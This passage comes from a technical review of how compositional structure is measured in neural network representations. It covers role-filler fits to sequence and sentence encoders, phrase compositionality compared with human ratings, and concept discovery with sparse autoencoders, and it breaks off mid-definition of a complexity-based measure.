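Each fit was evaluated by replacing the encoder's output with the fitted codes and passing them to the network's original decoder, without further training. Substitution accuracy is the share of test sequences for which the decoder then produces the right output.

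This can reveal errors that add little to the average distance. If the two role vectors in the example were (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), the second column would shrink to (−0.2, 0.1) or (0.2, −0.1). A model without roles could predict zeros for that column and miss each code by only about 0.22. But the decoder would receive identical codes for "A then B" and "B then A", so it would get at least one wrong.

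A fit can also miss variance in the representations that the decoder doesn't need. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted such models to small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six items. The average R² was 0.94, yet the original decoders gave the right output for 99.97% of the fitted codes.

High substitution accuracy shows that the fitted model captures what the decoder needs, but not that everything in the model is also in the network. The model receives the actual sequence, so its codes may contain information that the network's own codes lack.

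### Digit sequences

The first networks had to read up to six digits, compress them into a single vector and reproduce them. Those that read from left to right reproduced 99.9% of sequences correctly. Bidirectional roles gave a substitution accuracy above 0.99 for these networks, compared with 0.87 for left-to-right roles and 0.11 for right-to-left roles. Only tree roles worked well for networks that processed the digits along the branches of a tree. No scheme worked for networks that read in both directions, but these networks reproduced only 83% of the sequences correctly.

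Ten digits and 21 bidirectional roles give 210 possible bindings. Each binding contributes one vector of 60 numbers, so the fit can use at most 12,600 numbers to reproduce the 2.4 million in the 40,000 training codes. A lookup table would need far more numbers and would fail on new sequences.

Bidirectional roles let the model fit each sequence length separately, because a digit's positions from the left and from the right together determine the length, so no role occurs at two lengths. This helps with a network that updates its code after every digit, since each update may change how it encodes earlier digits. The improvement from 0.87 to 0.99 may only mean that a digit's contribution depends on the length of the sequence.

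McCoy and colleagues also trained left-to-right networks on other tasks. Interleaving means taking digits alternately from the two ends of the sequence. The substitution accuracies were:

| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Wickelroles | Tree | Bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
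| Interleave | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Sorting doesn't depend on the order of the input, and a model without positions fits almost as well as any other on that task. McCoy and colleagues conclude that recurrent networks learn compositional codes only when the task requires them, but "order-sensitive" would be more accurate than "compositional", because a plain sum of digit vectors is compositional too. When they combined different encoders and decoders, the type of decoder influenced which roles fitted best more than the type of encoder did.

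### Sentence encoders

The same method gave much weaker results for four networks that convert English sentences into vectors. InferSent and SPINN had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Skip-thought to predict neighbouring sentences, and the Stanford sentiment model to rate film reviews. These are the errors of the fits, divided by the error of a fit to random vectors:

| Encoder | Tree roles | Left-to-right roles | Bag-of-words |
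|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Skip-thought | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Stanford sentiment | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| SPINN | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

In most cases, including information about where the words are reduces the error only slightly. Since these encoders have no decoder that reproduces the sentence, McCoy and colleagues trained classifiers on the original codes and checked how often they gave the same answers for the fitted codes. Roles made a marked difference on only one of the four tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, the classifier for SPINN gave the same answer for 76% of fitted codes with tree roles and 58% without roles. For Skip-thought, agreement was 36–37% under every scheme, about what guessing among the three labels would give.

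The encoders were somewhat sensitive to order. McCoy and colleagues constructed analogies such as "I see now" − "I see" = "you know now" − "you know", which hold under some role schemes and fail under others. The analogies that hold only if order is irrelevant had the largest errors for all four encoders. The codes therefore seem to be mostly sums of words, with incomplete information about structure.

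### Learning the roles

An experimenter who chooses the roles may not think of the right ones. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a second recurrent network to assign them. This network processes the whole input and gives each word a weighted mixture of 50 role vectors. Training penalizes it for mixing several roles in one word and for using the same role twice in an input.

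They applied this to SCAN, a set of 20,910 artificial commands that a network has to translate into actions. For example, "jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping. Their target network compressed each command into 100 numbers and translated 98.47% of test commands correctly. The substitution accuracies were:

| Roles | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned, with mixtures allowed | 94.8% |
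| Learned, keeping only the strongest role | 81.7% |
| Learned, one role per word, model fitted again | 92.4% |
| Wickelroles | 44.0% |
| Bidirectional | 10.7% |
| Right-to-left | 7.0% |
| Left-to-right | 6.7% |
| Bag-of-words | 4.5% |
| Tree | 4.3% |

The 92.4% is the most convincing result. A mixture of roles can encode a detailed summary of the whole command, which makes the fit very flexible. With one role per word, the model used only 16 of the 50 roles, and SCAN has 13 words, so at most 208 vectors had to account for all the codes.

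Soulos and colleagues also worked out 47 rules by hand for when the model uses each role, and these rules reproduce the model's choices for 98.7% of commands. For instance, role 30 occurs only with "and", while role 17 occurs only in commands that contain "after", which reverses the order of the two actions. Many of the other roles give a word's position within its part of the command.

Some of the rules are less like grammar. In a command without "and" or "after", "opposite" has role 8 if the command ends with "twice", role 34 if it ends with "thrice" and role 2 if it contains neither. The contribution of "opposite" therefore depends on another word, which would count as an interaction in an additive model with one vector per word. Here, the choice of role accounts for that dependence. Soulos and colleagues suggest that such a complicated scheme might help explain why networks of this kind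 fail on harder tests of new SCAN combinations.

Learned roles didn't reveal much more structure in the four sentence encoders. For InferSent, they reduced the error by only 7% compared with bag-of-words. For Skip-thought, the error was higher than with bag-of-words, even though the role learner could have matched bag-of-words by giving every word the same role. The penalty on repeated roles may have prevented it from finding that solution.

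### Replacing one constituent

Soulos and colleagues also edited the target network's own codes. To turn "jump opposite left" into "jump around left", one subtracts the binding for "opposite" and adds the one for "around". According to their rules, the role of "left" changes as well, from 26 to 22. The complete edit is

E′ = E − [opposite:2] − [left:26] + [around:3] + [left:22],

where E is the network's code and the brackets stand for fitted contributions. The decoder should now alternate left turns and jumps. Soulos and colleagues report high accuracy even after several replacements in a row. In one example, they changed five words of "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice" one at a time, and the output was right after every step.

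This test adds less to substitution than it might seem to. Write E as f̂(old) + e, where f̂(old) is the fitted code for the old command and e is what the fit missed. The edit replaces every fitted part that differs between the two commands, so

E′ = f̂(new) + e.

If substitution already works for the new command, the edit can fail only if e interferes. For example, e might interfere if it contained a second copy of "opposite" that the decoder also used. A successful edit is evidence against such a copy and shows that the fitted parts work alongside whatever else is in the code.

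### When a fit has too much freedom

More roles don't always give a better fit. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) repeated the copying, reversing and interleaving experiments with letters and four types of network, including transformers, the design behind most language models. The 729 Wickelroles did worse than the 21 bidirectional roles in every case. The bidirectional fits had an average substitution accuracy of at least 0.97 in all 12 combinations of network and task.

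A role scheme can be as permissive as an unrestricted composition function. If a digit's role included all the other digits in its sequence, the model could memorise the training codes, though testing it on new sequences would reveal this.

Even with few roles, M can assign an unrelated vector to every binding if the filler and role vectors are long enough. The vector for "C in third place" then needn't have anything in common with the one for "C in first place". This was possible in the SCAN fit, since each of the 13 words had a vector of 100 numbers and each of the 50 roles had one of 50. Testing on new sequences doesn't reveal the problem if they consist of familiar bindings.

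McCoy and colleagues therefore left some bindings out of the fit, for example by excluding every sequence with a C in third place, and tested the model on sequences that contained them. A decoder might still succeed by elimination. If it can recover which letters are present and where the familiar ones go, a single letter with an unfamiliar binding must go in the one remaining place. With three such letters there are six possible arrangements, so guessing would succeed a sixth of the time. For larger numbers of missing bindings, average accuracy was well above this kind of guessing baseline in every case except the transformer trained on interleaving. As a control, McCoy and colleagues also built codes with and without a systematic way of binding letters to positions, and the fit generalized to missing bindings only for the codes that had one.

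This is much better evidence for role-filler binding than substitution accuracy on familiar bindings, because it shows that a letter's contribution in one position helps predict its contribution in another.

### Larger models

Large language models produce a vector for every word or part of a word at every layer, rather than compressing a sentence into one vector. In one set of experiments, McCoy and colleagues used the vector for the full stop, which can contain information about everything before it. In seven models, they trained new decoders to reconstruct the preceding list or sentence from this vector, then gave the decoders fitted codes in its place.

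The fitted vectors worked well, sometimes better than the originals. For sentences with varied grammar, the decoder for the middle layer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS reproduced 71% exactly from the model's own vectors and 96% from the fitted ones. McCoy and colleagues think the language model has an imprecise version of a symbolic structure, which the fit makes precise. But the fitted model also receives the sentence itself, so it can supply words that are missing from the language model's vector at the full stop. The result shows that the decoder can read sums of bindings, but not that the language model retained all the information in them.

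Zhang and McCoy fitted sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" in a similar way. R² was above 0.90 for three models designed to represent whole texts as vectors, and above 0.60 for the vector at the full stop in three language models. These scores are weak evidence of binding, because the sentences all have the same form and an additive model with separate vectors for "chef as subject" and "chef as object" could fit them just as well.

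*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) applies roles and fillers to the board game Othello. The 64 squares are the roles, and the fillers are "empty", "current player" and "opponent". The method reads each square's filler from a network's representation instead of reconstructing the representation from the squares and their fillers. It therefore tests whether the board can be read from the representation, but not how much of the representation the squares and fillers explain.

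In the most demanding of the recent experiments, which uses GPT-OSS's own output, McCoy and colleagues gave the model six kinds of problem, including arithmetic, logical deductions, short Python programs and turning active sentences into passive ones. At every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the problem with fitted ones, except for text common to all problems of that kind. Each fitted vector encoded the current word and all the words before it, using roles that depended on the task. For example, one role stood for the subject noun as represented at the object's adjective. With the fitted vectors, average accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-OSS's normal accuracy on every task.

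They then edited individual bindings. Changing 3 to 8 in "−2 + 3 * −4" should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98.0% of the time, and moving a prepositional phrase worked 89.2% of the time. The average success rate over 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

Moving a word is better evidence of structure than replacing one. Replacing a word usually worked almost as well with edits to only that word's own vectors, which is close to changing the input. For moving a word, editing only the vectors of the words directly involved was much less effective, so the information about structure must be spread over other words too.

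The fits to GPT-OSS also predicted missing bindings well above the baseline on every task except arithmetic. So the results from small networks carry over to a large one, at least for short problems whose structure the experimenter already knows. However, the researchers left the bindings out only when they fitted their own model, and GPT-OSS may have seen the same words in the same positions during training. A network could have systematic codes for familiar bindings and still fail on new ones. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object.

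## Checking the fit against human judgements of phrases

With the hand-built languages, researchers could check a measure against the structure they had built in. With phrases in a human language, they can check it against people's judgements of how far each phrase's meaning follows from its words. A graduate student is a kind of student, and the word "graduate" specifies which kind. A gravy train is an easy way to make money and has nothing to do with gravy or trains.

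Suppose we fit an additive model to a network's vectors for two-word phrases. If the vectors reflect meaning, the sum of the vectors for "graduate" and "student" should be close to the vector for "graduate student", while the same calculation for "gravy train" should be further off. Errors should therefore be larger for phrases that people rate as less compositional. A lower error isn't always better, because the model would also fit well if the network wrongly represented a gravy train as a kind of train.

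### Two-word phrases in newspaper text

Andreas ran this test in 2019 with ratings from *An Empirical Study on Compositionality in Compound Nouns* (Reddy, McCarthy and Manandhar, 2011), which asked online workers to judge compound nouns. The ratings run from 0 to 5, with "gravy train" near the bottom and "graduate student" near the top.

Andreas learned 100-dimensional vectors from 250 million words of newspaper text, using a method that predicts each word from its neighbours. He treated every rated compound as a single word, so "gravy train" got its own vector from the sentences it occurs in. He then computed TRE, using addition to combine word vectors and cosine distance to compare the result with the compound's vector.

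The rank correlation between error and rating was −0.34 (p < 0.01). The phrases with the lowest errors were "application form", "polo shirt" and "research project", and those with the highest were "fine line", "lip service" and "nest egg". Andreas presents this as a reproduction of Salehi, Cook and Baldwin's *A Word Embedding Approach to Predicting the Compositionality of Multiword Expressions* (2015). The main difference is that he searched for the word vectors instead of taking them as given.

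The examples are convincing, but the correlation is modest. Its square is 0.12, so the errors account for about 12% of the variation in the ranks. If both scores are roughly normally distributed, people consider the phrase with the lower error more compositional in about 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

Fitting the word vectors may add some noise to the phrase errors. Let e be the gap between a phrase's vector and the sum of its words' own vectors, and suppose the fit covers the single words as well as the phrases. If the two words occur in no other phrase, a fit with squared Euclidean distance moves each word's vector by e/3 and leaves e/3 as the phrase's error. If the words also occur in many regular phrases, those phrases keep the word vectors close to their original values, and nearly all of e remains. Two equally irregular phrases can get different errors because of the other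 phrases in the dataset. Cosine distance changes the fractions but doesn't remove the problem.

### Phrases inside language models

Emmy Liu and Graham Neubig ran a much larger test in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022). They took two codes for each phrase from the last layer of each of four language models: BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. One code is the average of the vectors for all the phrase's tokens (words or parts of words). The other is the vector of a single token, which is a special marker at the start for the first three models and the last token for GPT-2.

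The 823,000 phrases come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of texts with annotated grammar. Each phrase splits into two parts according to its grammar, such as "in" and "the marketplace". Liu and Neubig took the models' codes for the two parts as given and compared six rules for combining them:

- add the codes of the two parts
- copy the left part's code
- copy the right part's code
- take a weighted sum, with one weight for all left parts and one for all right parts
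- take a weighted sum and add a constant vector (the affine rule)
- apply a small neural network to the two codes

The rules were fitted on 90% of the phrases and tested on other phrases. The affine rule usually did best. It has only two weights and one constant vector, so it can't memorise hundreds of thousands of phrases.

The raw scores are misleading, however, because RoBERTa's marker vectors point in almost the same direction for every phrase, a property called anisotropy. Even copying the left part's vector gives a cosine similarity of 0.9985. To correct for this, Liu and Neubig divided each rule's average error by the average distance between its predictions and the vector of a random phrase. A ratio of 1 means that the predictions are, on average, no closer to the right phrase than to a random one. The last column below gives results from their comparison with human ratings, which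 is discussed later.

| Code | Cosine similarity, affine rule | Error ratio, affine rule | Error ratio, copying the right part | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, marker | 0.932 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| RoBERTa, marker | 0.9995 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| DeBERTa, marker | 0.9997 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| BERT, average | 0.907 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| RoBERTa, average | 0.990 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
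| DeBERTa, average | 0.963 | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2, average | 0.998 | 0.35 | 0.42 | −0.05 |

(The published ratios for GPT-2's last token are identical to those for BERT's marker, presumably by mistake, so the table omits that code.)

DeBERTa's marker has the highest cosine similarity in the table but also the worst error ratio. For most of the codes, copying the right part does nearly as well as the affine rule. The right part is often the longer one, so much of the good fit may only show that "in the marketplace" has a code similar to that of "the marketplace". This is a much weaker result than finding a rule that combines the two parts.

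Averaging also builds some compositionality into the codes. If a token's vector didn't depend on its neighbours, the average for a phrase with m tokens on the left and n on the right would be

(m · left average + n · right average) / (m + n),

apart from the special tokens. In a long phrase, most tokens keep the same close neighbours when we split it, so their vectors probably change little. This may be why longer phrases fit better when the code is an average (correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 between length and fit), with no consistent trend for the marker codes.

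The fit also varied with the type of phrase. With averages, pairs of proper nouns such as "Honolulu Harbor" fitted relatively badly, as expected for names. With single-token codes, even simple phrases such as "the way" fitted badly, which is harder to explain. Named entities scored lower than other phrases for every code except RoBERTa's marker.

### Idioms and matched phrases

In earlier datasets of two-word phrases, including the one Andreas used, people tend to rate frequent phrases as more compositional. Rare phrases also give a network less text to learn from, so their vectors may be noisier and harder to fit. Together, these effects could produce a correlation like his even if the fitting errors had nothing to do with meaning.

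Liu and Neubig therefore matched each idiom with ordinary phrases that had the same grammatical pattern and a similar frequency. For instance, they matched "sail under false colors" with "distribute among poor parishioners". Three graduate students rated 1,001 phrases from 1 (not compositional) to 3 (fully compositional). The matching worked, since frequency had almost no correlation with the ratings (0.008).

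The best correlation between model and human scores was 0.19, for RoBERTa's marker. Five of the eight codes had correlations between −0.05 and 0.02. Liu and Neubig also looked at pairs in which people had rated the idiom as less compositional than its match. RoBERTa's marker gave the same ordering in 60% of these pairs, the best result, and BERT's marker did so in 46%.

Disagreement among the raters can't explain such low figures. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.66, where 1 is perfect. If we treat this as the reliability of one rater, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.86, and a perfect measure of what they agree on would correlate with that average at about 0.92.

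Another test compared the models with people on which part of a phrase contributes more to its meaning. For "noble gas", for example, people chose "gas", while RoBERTa's code for the phrase was closer to "noble". The models matched people's choices in 44–53% of cases. The printed formula counts a case as correct when the more important part is *farther* from the phrase, which must be either a typo or a mistake in the analysis. Reversing it would give 47–56%, which is still close to chance.

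### Newer embedding models

The closest follow-up is *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025). It compares BERT with embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, which turn text into vectors for uses such as search. The data are 8,956 English compounds written as one word, such as "bookstore" and "dumbbell", with human ratings of how predictable each compound's meaning is from its parts. Some of the compounds also have a second set of transparency ratings.

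They measured how much the distribution of similarities between predicted and actual vectors differs from the distribution of similarities between random pairs of compounds. The measure is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they don't overlap.

| Model | Cosine similarity, addition | Separation from random pairs | Correlation with predictability | Correlation with transparency |
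|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Mistral | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| OpenAI | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| BERT | 0.89 | 0.29 | −0.11 | −0.05 |

BERT has the highest similarity and the lowest separation, again because of anisotropy. For the other three models, addition works far better than chance, and the correlations with human ratings are all positive. But correlations of 0.22 to 0.39 are too weak to support Nagar and colleagues' conclusion that the models behave consistently with human judgements. The newer models mainly improved the fit. Their agreement with people is about as weak as in the 2019 experiment, although the phrases and ratings differ too much for a close comparison.

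Ridge regression, which fits full matrices, gave slightly higher similarities than addition. For OpenAI's model, the regression takes 6,144 input numbers per compound and is fitted to fewer than 9,000 compounds. Nagar and colleagues describe a train-test split only for their neural network. If they scored the regression on the same compounds they fitted it to, some of its advantage may come from overfitting.

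They also invented compounds such as "zoodough". With Mistral's model, addition fitted these as well as real compounds (0.86 and 0.85), and they infer that compositionality comes from the models' architecture rather than training. That doesn't follow, because training shaped every vector they measured. The right comparison would be an untrained network with the same architecture. A simpler explanation is that "zoodough" contains the spelling of "zoo" and "dough", so the network receives much the same input for the whole as for the parts.

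BERT's poor result may depend on the choice of code. Nagar and colleagues used its marker, which also did not track ratings in the 2022 study, whereas BERT's averaged vectors reached 0.13. *The 'aftermath' of compounds* (Joshi, 2025) found that BERT matched human transparency ratings better than GloVe, an older method with one fixed vector per word.

In *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis*, Mi, Atefi and colleagues (2026) hid one word of an idiom at a time and measured how much this changed the sentence's similarity to a paraphrase without the idiom. They did not fit a composition rule. Across BERT and its 2024 successor ModernBERT, the best correlation with human ratings was 0.24. This is probably too high, because it is the best result from many combinations of layer, distance and scoring method.

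One can also replace ratings with questions that have a right answer. For example, a trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat isn't. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, asked four families of language models what such expressions imply, and trained classifiers to read the answers from the models' internal states. The classifiers beat chance throughout, while the models' own answers were erratic. On one test, five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33, the score for giving the same answer to every question when the two answers are equally common. So the prompts may have failed to elicit what the models could do. The classifiers show only that the information can be read from the internal states, which doesn't require those states to encode it compositionally.

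### Why the fit and the ratings diverge

A composition rule can fit phrase representations well on average even if its errors don't match human ratings. The average fit depends on the large differences between phrases, such as those between "the marketplace" and "almost a year". Agreement with the ratings depends on the errors the rule leaves, and many things besides idiomatic meaning can affect those. In the extreme case, a network that represents every idiom literally would have tiny errors throughout, and their order would not indicate which phrases are idiomatic.

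Length is one such influence. For the rated phrases in the 2022 study, scores from RoBERTa's averaged vectors correlated with length at 0.37, while human ratings correlated with it at only 0.06. But holding length constant lowers RoBERTa's correlation with the ratings only from 0.14 to about 0.13, so the weak correlation isn't due to length.

People rate frequent noun compounds as more compositional, but Mi and colleagues found that people rate frequent idioms as less decomposable. A dataset's mix of phrases could therefore strengthen or weaken a model's correlation with human ratings. *Collecting and Investigating Features of Compositionality Ratings* notes that few researchers have examined how properties like frequency affect the ratings or the models' predictions.

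Anisotropy can also distort the order of the errors. The error ratio doesn't correct this, because dividing every phrase's error by the same number leaves the order unchanged. Subtracting the average vector before measuring the angles could change the order and would be easy to add to these studies.

Some of the disagreement arises because people use their knowledge of how the parts of a phrase are related when they rate it. They know that a bookstore sells books and that a toothache is an ache in a tooth, so both seem transparent, but a sum of two vectors has no separate term for the relation. Ratings also depend on whether the question asks if the meaning can be predicted from the words or divided among them. Nobody could guess what "spill the beans" means from its words, but once we know, we can match "spill" to "reveal" and "beans" to "secrets". The phrase is therefore decomposable but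 not predictable, and an additive model that uses the ordinary vector for "beans" would probably fit it badly.

A large error can also reflect what a network has learned about a particular thing. Among pairs of names, "Alexander Hamilton" had one of the lowest compositionality scores for RoBERTa's marker, and "Dr. Volgelstein" had one of the highest. If a network has learned facts about Hamilton, its code for his full name should differ from the code predicted from "Alexander" and "Hamilton" separately.

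Finally, the human ratings and the networks' representations may reflect different meanings of the same phrase. Liu and Neubig told their raters to consider the idiomatic meaning and to look up phrases they didn't know, but gave the models each phrase on its own. The 2019 vectors mix all the uses of a phrase in the newspaper text. One could instead compare the error for "kicked the bucket" in a sentence about a death and in a sentence about a clumsy cleaner. The phrase's words, length and frequency would be the same in both, so a consistently larger error for the idiomatic use would be much better evidence that the error depends on meaning.

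## When the concepts are not known in advance

Every fit described so far required the experimenter to specify the concepts. Soulos and colleagues let a network learn the roles, but they still supplied the words that filled them. An agent that learns from pictures may divide up the world differently from the experimenter, and a fit that uses the wrong concepts can miss compositional structure in the agent's representations.

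### A regular code with a score of zero

Suppose objects come in three colours and three shapes, each numbered from 0 to 2, and an agent represents each object with two numbers. One is the sum of the colour and shape numbers, and the other is their difference. Both wrap around at 3, so a sum of 4 becomes 1 and a difference of −1 becomes 2.

| | Shape 0 | Shape 1 | Shape 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
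| Colour 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Colour 2 | (2, 2) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

An additive model fits perfectly if we list each object's sum and difference as its concepts, but its R² is 0 if we list colour and shape instead. Every row and column averages (1, 1), so the model's best prediction from colour and shape is (1, 1) for all nine objects. Shuffled codes on a grid of this size have an average R² of 0.5. The hand-built entangled languages caused a similar problem for measures designed for one symbol per attribute.

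A score so far below chance is a clue, because arbitrary codes would rarely balance out so exactly, but it doesn't show which concepts to try. Trying many lists of concepts and keeping the one that fits best makes random codes look compositional too. With the earlier codes 1, 3, 2 and 8, we can get an R² of 0.86 just by choosing how to arrange the four objects in a grid. Nine objects allow 5,040 different grids, even if we ignore the order of the rows and columns and which attribute is which.

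Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, give the general form of the problem. Suppose the codes are y = Wz, where W holds the concept vectors and z says how much of each concept is present. For any invertible matrix M,

y = (WM)(M⁻¹z),

so a different set of vectors, in different amounts, reproduces the same codes exactly. A method that discovers concepts therefore needs some reason besides the fit to prefer one list over another.

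### Compositional Concept Extraction

In *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, Adam Stein and colleagues choose concepts by the angles between their vectors. They first looked at known concepts, averaging a network's codes over all the pictures that contain each one. After they subtracted the overall average, the colour vectors were roughly at right angles to the shape vectors, but not to each other. Their method, Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE), searches for vectors with this pattern:

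1. Start with a random subspace, meaning a small set of directions, and project the codes onto it.
2. Sort the projected codes into clusters.
3. Adjust the subspace to make the clusters tighter and further apart, then return to step 2 until the result settles. The cluster centres are the concepts of one attribute, such as red, green and blue.
4. Remove this subspace from the codes and start again for the next attribute.

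Steps 2 and 3 maximise

Sil(ZP, L) + Σ cos(CₖPᵀ, Ĉₖ),

where Z holds the codes, P is the subspace and L assigns codes to clusters. Sil is the silhouette score, which is high when codes lie much closer to their own cluster than to the others. The second term keeps each cluster centre Cₖ pointing the same way as Ĉₖ, the average of that cluster's full codes. CCE needs no concept labels, but the user has to choose the number of attributes, the number of concepts in each, and the size of the subspaces.

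Additivity doesn't require right angles, though they are a convenient assumption. A code can be perfectly additive even if the vector for "blue" leans towards the one for "square", but removing the colour subspace would then also remove part of the shape. Right angles aren't evidence of additivity either. Stein and colleagues derive the pattern by assuming that the code of every combination is a random draw. If those draws are independent, the code is holistic but has the same pattern.

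To score the concepts it finds, they use a relative of tree reconstruction error. For each code z, they take the vectors of the concepts known to be present and find the non-negative weights that minimise

‖z − Σ λᵢR(cᵢ)‖,

where R(cᵢ) is the vector found for concept cᵢ. The score is the average of these distances. Every input gets its own weights, so "blue" can count double in one picture and not at all in the next. This is a weaker requirement than a fixed contribution, and computing the score still takes labels.

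They also test whether a linear model can detect a composite such as "red sphere" from how closely a code points towards "red" and towards "sphere". The table gives both results for generated pictures of objects, photographs of birds that vary in colour and size, and true or false statements on three topics. Precision is at most 1.

| Concept vectors | Error: objects | Error: birds | Error: statements | Precision: objects | Precision: birds | Precision: statements |
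|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages from labels | 3.162 | 0.462 | 3.743 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| CCE | 3.163 | 0.459 | 3.689 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Principal components | 3.684 | 0.472 | 3.975 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Ordinary clustering | 3.474 | 0.496 | 3.727 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Random vectors | 4.925 | 0.545 | 4.348 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

CCE works very well on the generated objects, where its vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with the labelled averages. On birds and statements, it has the lowest error but detects composites no better than ordinary clustering. Its error there is slightly lower than the labelled averages' error, so the vectors with the lowest error don't necessarily represent the right concepts.

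CCE also found a concept that nobody had labelled, birds in people's hands. Adding its vector to the vector for white birds picked out pictures of white birds in hands. A discovery method should produce results like this, but Stein and colleagues named the concepts by looking at the best-matching pictures and show only a few examples.

### Composites instead of parts

Most other methods do not constrain the vectors to compose, a criticism made in *Intrinsic Concept Extraction Based on Compositional Interpretability* (2026). The best-known are sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each code as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a long learned list. A sparse autoencoder is like an additive fit that also infers which concepts each input contains. In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the weights, which pushes most weights to zero.

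That penalty can favour composites. If "red" is (1, 0) and "triangle" is (0, 1), a red triangle has the code (1, 1). Building that code from the two separate vectors takes a weight of 1 on each, for a total of 2. A single "red triangle" vector of the same length, (0.71, 0.71), needs a weight of only 1.41. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also warns that an autoencoder can activate fewer units by learning "red triangle" when "red" and "triangle" often occur together.

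In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested this on a tiny network that compresses four features into two numbers. The inputs imitate objects with one of two colours and one of two shapes. The network stored the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. When colour and shape always had the same strength, the autoencoders mostly learned the diagonals, each of which represents a colour-shape pair. Only one of five runs found any feature for an individual colour or shape.

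Readers objected that the pairs are this dataset's natural units because every code lies on a diagonal, and Anders agreed. The diagonals are the sum and difference of the two axes, and nothing in the codes marks the original axes as special, which is the same problem described at the start of this section.

In another dataset, the strengths of colour and shape varied independently, so the codes filled the whole square. The autoencoders found the diagonals even more cleanly. The penalty can explain this, because the diagonals use less total weight on average. When the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the total weight averages 1 with separate vectors for colour and shape. With the diagonals, it is √2 times the larger strength, which averages 0.94.

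The penalty stops favouring pairs if features also occur alone. When three quarters of the inputs have only a colour or only a shape, separate vectors need an average weight of 0.63, while diagonals need 0.77. Anders and colleagues found the separate features more often with such inputs, but still not reliably, so the remaining failures probably come from the training procedure.

They also tried penalising similar vectors, which didn't help. The penalty couldn't have separated the two solutions, because the four diagonals make the same angles with one another as the four original directions. The same problem affects *C²R* (2026), which uses the average similarity between each vector and its nearest neighbour to measure how far an autoencoder has learned composites. By that measure, the pairs in the toy network would look as basic as the parts.

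Two colours and two shapes are an extreme case because there are as many pairs as parts. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 pairs but only 20 parts, so limiting an autoencoder to a short list favours parts over pairs. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a general result of this kind. Suppose every code is a sum of at most K basic vectors, different small combinations always give different codes, and the combinations are varied enough. Then any shorter list that reproduces the codes exactly must use at least 2K vectors for at least one code. The toy network doesn't meet these conditions because opposite features on one axis cancel out.

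Peng and colleagues also trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 vectors on two large text-embedding models. About 70% of the vectors from autoencoders of size 4K had a match in every larger one. Some broad concepts split into narrower ones at intermediate sizes, then reappeared in the largest autoencoders. This is good evidence that the vectors aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they are primitives, since a common composite might also turn up at every size.

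Simulated data allow a stricter test because the true concepts are known. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained autoencoders on some combinations of concepts and tested them on others. The autoencoders recovered the concepts poorly in new combinations, and the vectors they learned pointed in substantially wrong directions. A slower method that infers the concepts separately for each code did no better with the learned vectors, but was nearly perfect with the true ones.

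A discovered list can also contain too many vectors for one concept. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) consider a network that represents an ordered pair by x + Ay, where the matrix A marks the second position. An autoencoder would probably find one vector for "cats" in the first position and an unrelated one for "cats" in the second. The argument is theoretical, but the role-filler fits to sequence networks suggest that such codes occur.

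### The shortest description

A preference for short descriptions can choose the concepts and also guard against trivial codes. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, start from the Kolmogorov complexity K of a set of codes Z, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They assume that this program describes each code with a sentence of symbols and then uses a rule to turn the sentences into codes. Compositionality is the ratio

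C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W) = [K(p) + K(W|p) + K(f) + K(Z|W, f)] / [K(f) + K(Z|W, f)].

The terms are:

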